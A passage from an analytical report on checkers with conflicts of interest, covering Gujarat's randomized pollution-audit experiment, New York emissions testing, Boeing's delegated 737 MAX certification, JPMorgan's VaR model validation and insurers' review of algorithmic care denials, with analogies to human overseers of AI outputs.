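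Neither experiment can show how large the effect would be in a real audit. The participants did not risk losing a licence, damaging their firm's reputation or being sued, so the experiments could overstate the problem. They could just as easily understate it, because the participants had no long friendship with the client's finance director.

Real investors also differ from those in the laboratory. A large company has thousands of shareholders. Most know little about its auditor, and some plan to sell soon and would welcome a flattering profit figure. Insurers that pay for private credit ratings show that investors don't always want the strictest assessment. A real test would have to take the choice of auditor away from the company being audited without giving it to anyone else who gains from a particular result.

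## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the test of random assignment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this kind in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors to half the factories in their experiment instead of letting those factories choose. They also had engineering colleges repeat many of the auditors' measurements. Studies of appraisers, rating agencies and company auditors mostly infer false reports from patterns, but these researchers could compare auditors' readings with second readings from the same chimney or drain.

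### The old system

Farmers in Gujarat went to court in 1995 because the state was letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of public programmes, including this audit scheme. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

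The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, compared with ten years for company auditors in the EU. Rotation limits the business an auditor can expect from one client, but a firm known for lenient reports could still use that reputation to win work from other factories.

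The low price of audits suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) noted that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back their audit work or given it up. The board trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't acting on them.

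### The new system

The experiment covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for this type of audit. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them were randomly assigned to a new system, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. This resembles the US Senate's plan for assigning credit raters, except that under the Senate's plan the bond seller would still have paid the rater.

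Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. The colleges' own audits covered only a different class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which readings the colleges would repeat. Rechecking a fifth of the approvals would be expensive for an overseer who approves thousands of AI outputs a year.

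The researchers announced no reward or penalty for accuracy in the first year, but in the second they tied pay to an accuracy score. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant was −1. They averaged the scores, giving air and water equal weight. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

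Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. The auditors there had no warning that their readings might be checked, and the results affected neither their pay nor the factories. These back-checks therefore show what auditors reported when they did not expect to be checked.

### What the back-checks found

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of factories had readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

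Bunching alone would not have proved that auditors were lying. True readings could also have bunched just below the limit if factories spent just enough on filters to meet it, or if the regulator had set it at a level most factories could just meet, but the true readings didn't bunch. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their equipment more carefully that day. That might explain part of the gap, but not why auditors reported fewer very clean factories than the back-checks found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring anything.

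The new system removed most of the difference between the auditors' reports and the back-checks.

| Difference between auditors' reports and back-checks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra readings within the limit, water only | 27.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Extra readings within the limit, air only | 31.1 points | −3.4 points |
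| Extra readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under the old system, about 56% of back-check readings were within the limit, but auditors reported that about 85% were. The new system cut this excess by 81%, to about 5.4 percentage points. More than 5.4% of individual readings may still have been wrong, because a factory that wrongly passed cancels out one that wrongly failed in these figures. Some auditors clearly kept adjusting their numbers. For particulate matter, they still placed 39% of factories just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

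Back-checks were convincing here because pollution is a physical quantity. Two clinicians can disagree in good faith about whether a patient still needs nursing care, so a second opinion would be a less conclusive check on the insurer's clinician than a second chimney reading is on an auditor.

### The same auditor under both systems

Duflo and colleagues checked whether the new system produced better reports only because it attracted better auditors. They could do this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Across all audit reports, readings at factories under the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to fall within the limit. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the difference was 18 points.

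So the firms knew how to report high pollution, and they did it more often when the factory wasn't choosing or paying them. Higher income probably doesn't explain the difference, since a firm could have used the extra money to improve all its audits. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than factories usually paid, which was less than the extra travel and laboratory work for a real audit cost, about 26,000 rupees.

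The evidence on individual firms has two weaknesses. Measured against back-checks, each firm's reports improved by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. The comparison is also between firms, not people, so a firm could have sent its most careful team to the factories under the new system. Still, the results are consistent with each other, and they suggest a different problem from the one in laboratory studies of auditors, where participants seemed to believe their own biased figures. A firm that reports differently depending on who is paying probably does so knowingly, and back-checks can deter that kind of dishonesty.

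### How much pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at the factories under both systems, whether or not they had filed audit reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

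The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think these readings were real, because the same factories had broken the rules before and had high readings for other pollutants.

Few factories moved from illegal to legal pollution levels. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance, and nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed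 behaviour mainly where the factory expected a serious penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive because the damage from each unit of pollution is uncertain and their cost estimate leaves out some of what factories spent on cleaning up.

### Which parts of the new system mattered

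The experiment introduced random assignment, the flat fee and back-checks together, and 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. The 81% reduction is therefore their combined effect, and it is unknown how much of it random assignment alone would have achieved.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests has a reason to skip them, even if appointed independently. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

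Only the bonus started later than the rest of the new system, in the second year. When it began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The higher readings were probably more honest, because auditors had been understating pollution and the factories were, if anything, getting cleaner. But the researchers also randomly reassigned auditors for the second year and showed them how accurate their first-year readings had been, so some of the rise might have come from a new auditor's fresh look or from embarrassment at a poor score. The bonus probably helped, but reports under the new system were already higher in the first season, before the bonus began.

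Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Auditors working under the old system became more accurate when a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that someone might now check those factories too. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, factories might learn to influence the assigned auditors, or the colleges might collude with the auditors they checked. But auditors who expected the new system to last would have had more future work to lose by cheating.

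### Vehicle tests in New York, where the customer still chooses

Vehicle emissions tests in New York State have a fixed price and government checks, but car owners choose the tester. They can go to private garages, petrol stations or dealers, which charge about $27 per test around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since a garage can't offer a cheaper test, it can attract customers by passing their cars, and may then earn far more from their repairs over the following years than from the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

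In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million car tests conducted at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of tests ended in failure, so this difference amounts to roughly one in every 80 failures. The first nearby rival seemed to matter most, with an effect about three times the average.

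Garages did not open in random places, so this is a correlation, but two details suggest that competition was the cause. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The effect was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

The best evidence comes from a difference in the testing rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete until someone drives the car for a while. The rules let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each additional rival garage was associated with a pass rate about 0.25 percentage points higher for older cars and almost no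 change for newer ones. A garage's location alone seems unlikely to explain that pattern.

Vehicle emissions tests show the same bunching as Gujarat's audits. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of results drops suddenly just past the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

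New York's experience suggests that fixing the price does not stop testers from competing for clients through leniency. It is weaker evidence about back-checks, because the state checked so few tests. Officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, or about one for every thousand tests, compared with one reading in five in Gujarat. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year, partly in response to customers' complaints. More frequent checks might have worked even with customers choosing their testers, but the study can't show that.

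### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat later adopted random assignment and fixed fees but not the back-checks. The board's leaders approved all three in 2012, then waited until 2015 for the High Court's permission. Since then, software has assigned auditors to factories at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports that the board was still assigning auditors this way for 2020–21.

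The board adopted only some of the tested reforms, although J-PAL describes it as having adopted them and expanded them across the state. According to 3ie, board officials in 2019 were reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have kept the board from adopting the rest.

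Without back-checks, it is hard to tell whether the later system works. In *Other important issues* (2022), India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that their air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. The office concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", but mainly because the reports lacked figures for total emissions and the public couldn't see them. It didn't say whether the auditors' readings were too low, and its sample included power stations and refineries, which differ from the small and medium-sized factories in the experiment. The review gives reason to doubt the later system, but it is not evidence that random assignment failed.

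The board also had less capacity to act on what auditors found. It had 728 approved posts in January 2018, and the state abolished 223 of them the next month. It supervised more than three times as many factories as in 2008 but collected only a quarter more pollution samples each year.

Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of Gujarat's system, but neither state had changed its rules by 2019. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to have a financial interest in the projects they audit. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeat measurements.

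The rules leave the questions of who pays the auditor and how much to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the factory or project, among an auditor's tasks. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules allow companies to hire auditors themselves. If the guidelines treat such audits as an exception to random assignment, factories could go back to choosing their own auditors.

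## Checkers employed by the company they check: Boeing and JPMorgan

In Gujarat, even lenient auditors worked for a different firm from the factory they audited. In US aircraft certification and bank risk modelling, many checkers work for the company they check, so their position is more like that of the insurer's clinician than that of any gatekeeper discussed so far. At Boeing, employees approve parts of new aircraft on the government's behalf. At JPMorgan, employees decided whether a trading unit could adopt a new way of measuring its own risk. Both companies had formal rules to keep these employees independent, but a serious fault still got through at each.

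### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American aircraft design before anyone can sell it. It has too few engineers to do all the work, so the law lets it delegate some to the manufacturers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that aviation authorities around the world do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

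The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 and had fully in place by 2009, it delegates authority to the company, which appoints employees now called unit members. Boeing's unit members act for the FAA when they approve a design, but Boeing pays, supervises and promotes them. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

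Boeing had about 1,500 unit members when it developed the 737 MAX airliner. The FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 members, and only six were senior. The FAA meant to delegate routine matters and keep the risky or novel ones. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was handling 79 of 91.

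### What the surveys of unit members measured

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39% said they had experienced such pressure, four in five of them more than once, and 29% of respondents worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The House committee's staff write in some places that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure, and in another that they "perceived potential" undue pressure. The weaker wording is probably closer to the survey, since Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* also quotes the phrase "potential undue pressure". That wording could cover an engineer who felt uneasy after a manager's remark but never changed a decision. Bloomberg also reports that the survey covered people working on a range of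 airliners, so the figure isn't specific to the 737 MAX.

Those who answered may also have been unusually unhappy. But 39% of 520 is about 200 people, or about one in seven of Boeing's unit members, even if nobody else felt pressure.

The causes they named included a heavy workload, tight schedules, and the double role of representing the FAA while serving as one of Boeing's own technical experts. All of these can create pressure without a manager asking for a dishonest approval. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed to Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure, but that is not very reassuring if more than a quarter of them were afraid to report it.

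Results from later surveys look better, though the questions were somewhat different. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, a Seattle Times article from August 2022, gives most of the figures, and Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* gives the response rate for 2019.

| Year | Who ran it | Who answered | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation or other consequences |
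|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | Over 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of those asked | 44% | 37% |
| 2021 | FAA | A sample | 35% voiced concerns about their independence | No figure given |
| 2022 | A Harvard professor hired by Boeing | 71% of just over 1,000 | Just under 14% | 24% |

Between 2019 and 2022, reported pressure fell by about two-thirds, but fear of retaliation fell by only about a third. The professor, Eugene Soltes, attributed the smaller drop in fear to "lingering doubt" among veterans, who mostly cited old examples of interference and wanted proof that things had changed. He added that about 20% of employees at any large multinational report such fear. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called 24% "a terrible result". Dostert's standard seems right here, because these employees stand in for a safety regulator, unlike most employees of a multinational.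 Fear also makes the figures for reported pressure less reliable, since someone who is afraid to report pressure to a manager may hesitate to report it in a survey the company commissioned.

### A question about MCAS that stayed inside Boeing

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble keeping an aircraft in trim, or steady balance, because MCAS kept activating. A unit member then asked whether airline pilots could counteract it if it activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and nobody told the FAA.

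Several other unit members knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". This cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots react. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the unit members never passed the result on because no rule specifically required them to. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. The crashes killed 346 people.

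The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, and their view that the FAA might have acted differently is a judgment about something that didn't happen. But internal Boeing documents support the basic facts. The documents contain no sign that anyone threatened the engineer who asked about repeated activation. Colleagues gave an answer that sounded reasonable, and no one pursued the question further.

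Boeing's procedures made that outcome likely. Unit members communicated with the FAA's specialists through managers and advisers, partly so that the specialists wouldn't be flooded with questions. An international team of regulators that reviewed the certification found that these layers kept concerns from reaching the FAA freely. A unit member who still had doubts would have had to go around colleagues and managers to question something Boeing had already declared compliant.

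The FAA might not have backed such a person either. The committee found cases in which senior FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In an FAA survey that ended in 2020, 56% of the certification staff who replied thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of those invited to take the wider survey responded.

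### The 2020 law against interference

Congress responded in December 2020. One of its new provisions, the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a company with delegated powers to interfere with a unit member's work. It applies to makers of large passenger and cargo aircraft. Supervisors can be fined for each violation, and unit members must promptly report any interference.

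The U.S. Code counts two things as interference. One is "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the unit member improperly. The other is having other duties that conflict with the delegated work. This second provision is unusually good because it covers the double role that Boeing's employees complained about in 2016 and doesn't require proof that anyone meant harm.

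But neither part clearly covers a disappointing pay rise. A manager who gives an awkward engineer 2% when colleagues get 4% has said nothing blatant and can usually give another reason. Laws that protect AI overseers from retaliation will face the same problem of proof.

The FAA gets most reports of interference through Boeing, which must pass on the allegations it receives. The FAA issued a notice on interference in 2022 and expanded it in 2023 to encourage unit members to speak to the agency directly. This lets them bypass the managers who filtered their questions during the 737 MAX's certification.

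Congress also took back some control over appointments. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new unit member a company selects. This addresses the FAA's 2021 complaint that Boeing was replacing departing veterans with younger employees who lacked the necessary expertise. But Boeing still proposes the candidates, so the FAA can reject someone unqualified but can't easily tell when Boeing has passed over a qualified engineer for objecting too often.

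### Fear of retaliation after the law

The same law required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel began work in March 2023, held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its unit members, and the panel found that this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough ranking (the order in which employees would be laid off).

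ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they hadn't received an expected rise after raising safety concerns. Contractors felt that Boeing scrutinised their jobs more or less closely depending on whether their reports were positive. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) adds that some unit members said managers had treated them differently or moved them to other work. In April 2024 the engineers' union SPEEA (2024) accused Boeing of withholding information about one alleged case of retaliation connected with the unit. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation.

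The panel didn't establish that any particular pay rise had been withheld as punishment, and an outsider probably never could. But if an engineer believes she will lose $3,000 a year and a safer place in the layoff ranking by refusing, that belief alone can deter her, because it raises C, the cost of an honest refusal.

The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. A month later, the Department of Transportation's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA had not made Boeing provide enough detail about allegations of undue pressure. Changes to the FAA's review process had also delayed the resolution of these allegations. Some FAA managers had started a request to give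 Boeing's unit more powers without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were under way.

The FAA's own factory inspections should raise p, the chance that someone catches a bad approval, but the same auditors found weaknesses in them. FAA inspectors completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, far more than the minimum. But they seldom came unannounced, as Gujarat's back-checkers always did. They also seldom came outside the weekday first shift, and Boeing could reschedule tasks without telling them.

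Pressure on unit members continued after the law took effect. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA found that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the member had judged that it did not meet the standards. The Senate Commerce Committee has also cited continued reports of undue pressure at Boeing since the 2024 audit.

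The 2025 case is at least partly encouraging, because the unit member identified the problem and the FAA found out about the pressure. The penalty was small for Boeing, even though the FAA used its maximum authority. The $3.1 million also covered hundreds of quality violations at two factories, including some connected to the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. In an earlier settlement, Boeing had paid $12 million for problems that mostly arose over five years in which it made more than $80 billion in gross profit. Fines of this size do little to offset the value to Boeing of delivering aircraft on time.

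### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose on loans and trades. A model that understates the possible losses lets traders take bigger positions, so banks have specialists called validators examine each model before anyone relies on it. They check whether its theory makes sense, whether its data are sound and how well its past predictions match what happened. Validators usually work for the same bank as the people who build the models.

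In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, set out what they expected of model validation in a letter known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the letter, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators need a reason to object, which comes from separation from the model's developers, suitable pay and a supportive culture. They also need enough skill to find the faults and enough authority that others will act on what they find.

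### How JPMorgan approved a model that halved its reported risk

Nine months later, JPMorgan's validators faced a test of all three. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank set a limit on the unit's value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in twenty.

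According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the unit went over its VaR limit in January 2012, and its positions pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The traders could have cut their positions, but the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. Meanwhile, the unit pressed for approval of a new VaR model that would produce lower figures.

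The validators approved the model on 30 January. The unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without the unit reducing its positions. The portfolio's face value then grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. By the end of 2012, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

The traders thought the old VaR model exaggerated their risk, and new international rules were about to require changes anyway, so replacing it with a model that gave a lower figure was not suspicious in itself. But the new model's designer was a mathematician in the trading unit who had never built a VaR model before, and the unit needed a low figure.

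JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the validators had required only limited back-testing, a comparison of the model's predictions with actual gains and losses, and had not analysed the results closely enough. The validators noted that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another, and that this was prone to error. They still approved the model, relying on the unit's commitment to automate the process later. The task force found some evidence that the validators had hurried because of the pressure, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook such flaws.

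After the losses became public in May 2012, the bank examined the spreadsheets and found a mistake in a formula that calculated daily changes in certain rates for the model. The formula should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct calculation was 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%. The spreadsheet calculated 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. The mistake halved every change the formula calculated, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

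In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It is unclear how much of that difference came from the formula error. The task force thought the error had probably lowered VaR, but it couldn't tell by how much, since the formula may not have affected every instrument. The unit had also expected the new method to produce a much lower figure even without mistakes.

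The model was also only one of several failures. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly tolerated them. Stricter validation of the model would have kept one more warning in place, but the bank might have ignored it too.

### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's earlier guidance. The new guidance still includes effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about changes. The definition no longer includes incentives, although the guidance mentions misaligned incentives between developers and validators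 as a possible conflict of interest.

The agencies now say that good validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on the validators' place in the organisation. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this, since its validators were outside the trading unit and still approved the model. But a bank supervisor can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of trading, whereas judging rigour requires redoing some of the validators' work.

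Two other provisions look risky given what happened in 2012. Under the new guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but "an urgent business need" may justify using it sooner with extra controls, such as usage limits. JPMorgan's traders would certainly have called their need urgent. The guidance also contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

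The guidance covers conventional statistical models and most AI, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. A bank that scores loan applications with a conventional model therefore has official guidance on who should challenge it, but if the bank gives the same job to an AI agent, it has to decide for itself how independent the challenger should be.

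### How pressure got around formal independence

Boeing's unit members legally represented the FAA, and JPMorgan's validators belonged to a separate group with the power to reject a model. People at both companies got the result they wanted without abolishing that independence.

During the 737 MAX's certification at Boeing, the main obstacle came after someone raised a concern. Colleagues could explain it away, managers could keep it from the FAA, and a narrow reading of the rules made silence look proper. Pay and layoff rankings had a slower effect. Over several years, engineers could learn from them which sort of person does well, without being threatened in any single case.

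JPMorgan's validators faced a deadline that the trading unit had created by exceeding its limits. Once senior managers had raised the bank's limit to cover the wait, a refusal would have meant telling the chief executive that the expected solution wasn't coming. The validators could avoid that by approving the model with conditions, which put their doubts on record but let the traders use the model before the repairs were made. They had the competence for effective challenge, because they could see that the spreadsheets were dangerous, but they lacked the influence to make the unit fix them first.

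An insurer could do the same to the clinician who reviews its software's recommendations, by letting her object to an early discharge on the record while the discharge goes ahead. Her sign-off protects a patient only if the recommendation can't take effect without it. If she signs off on a condition that isn't met, that should count as a refusal.

The surveys and interviews at Boeing are direct evidence that many checkers felt pressure, but only weak evidence that the pressure led them to miss any particular fault. At JPMorgan, the timing is stronger evidence that pressure affected the outcome, but the case involves a single approval, and ordinary carelessness could explain much of it.

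### What in-house checkers can do that outsiders can't

Giving the work to outsiders, the obvious remedy, could also go wrong, because in both companies insiders saw a warning sign in time and outsiders did not. Boeing's own people discovered that MCAS could activate repeatedly and that a pilot might respond too slowly. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing didn't learn about the 2016 redesign of MCAS until after the first crash. JPMorgan's validators noticed the hand-copied spreadsheets before any outside regulator did.

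Employees know which tests went badly and whom to ask about them. They can also raise a problem while a design is still cheap to change, but an outside inspector who arrives at the end may find hundreds of aircraft already built. Employees also far outnumber outside inspectors. To replace Boeing's 1,500 unit members, the FAA would have had to hire many of the same engineers away from Boeing and then keep their knowledge up to date.

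The safety record gives delegation some further support. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when company employees were doing most of the certification work. But most aircraft flying in those years had older designs, and better pilot training and air traffic control also made flying safer. The record therefore shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, without showing that delegation made it safer.

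These advantages are a reason to keep in-house checkers but remove the employer's control over the things that make them cautious. The expert panel's findings suggest that the employer should not control their salaries or layoff rankings, and the MCAS episode suggests that they should have a direct line to the regulator. The checkers would keep all their knowledge under both changes. But they would still work among people whose bonuses depend on delivery, so someone outside the company would need to repeat part of their work.

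An unusual arrangement between the FAA and Boeing could show how much an inspector's employer affects the results. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks, so both now inspect the same models from the same factories. If Boeing's inspectors consistently found fewer faults than the FAA's, that would suggest leniency, provided nobody had moved troublesome aircraft from one side's weeks to the other's.

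## Health insurers' clinicians who review algorithmic recommendations

A clinician at a health insurer may review dozens of algorithmic recommendations in a day, and her employer can count how many she completes. By contrast, Boeing's engineers and JPMorgan's validators could spend weeks on a single approval.

An insurer's clinician reviews either prior authorisation requests or claims. In prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay before treating the patient. In claim review, the insurer decides after the treatment whether to pay the bill. Software often assesses the case first, and the clinician mostly sees the cases it would refuse. When she signs off, she is therefore usually approving a denial, and if she overrides the software, the insurer pays.

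Law and policy often require a clinician to review these denials because they rest on a medical judgment that the patient doesn't need the care. The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* reports that many states require an insurer's medical directors, the doctors who decide coverage, to review the patient's file before denying a claim for medical reasons.

Most denials are never reviewed by anyone outside the insurer. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the Medicare plans run by private insurers. In 2023 these insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so roughly one denial in ten was reversed on appeal.

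### nH Predict and the 1% target

nH Predict is software that estimates how many days of care a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. According to Potter, it compares the patient with a database of about six million others. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, whose insurance business began using the tool in July 2019. Other insurers also hired naviHealth to manage nursing care.

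Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained the records of one such patient, a woman named Walter. Two days before her insurer's denial, the doctor who reviewed her case, a naviHealth medical director, cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days as part of the reasoning and asserted that she had recovered too well to qualify for more care. The records can't show whether the doctor would have decided differently without the estimate.

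STAT also reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projected length. STAT's summary in *Denied by AI*, from the Online Journalism Awards, describes employees who had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk being fired. Potter attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023.

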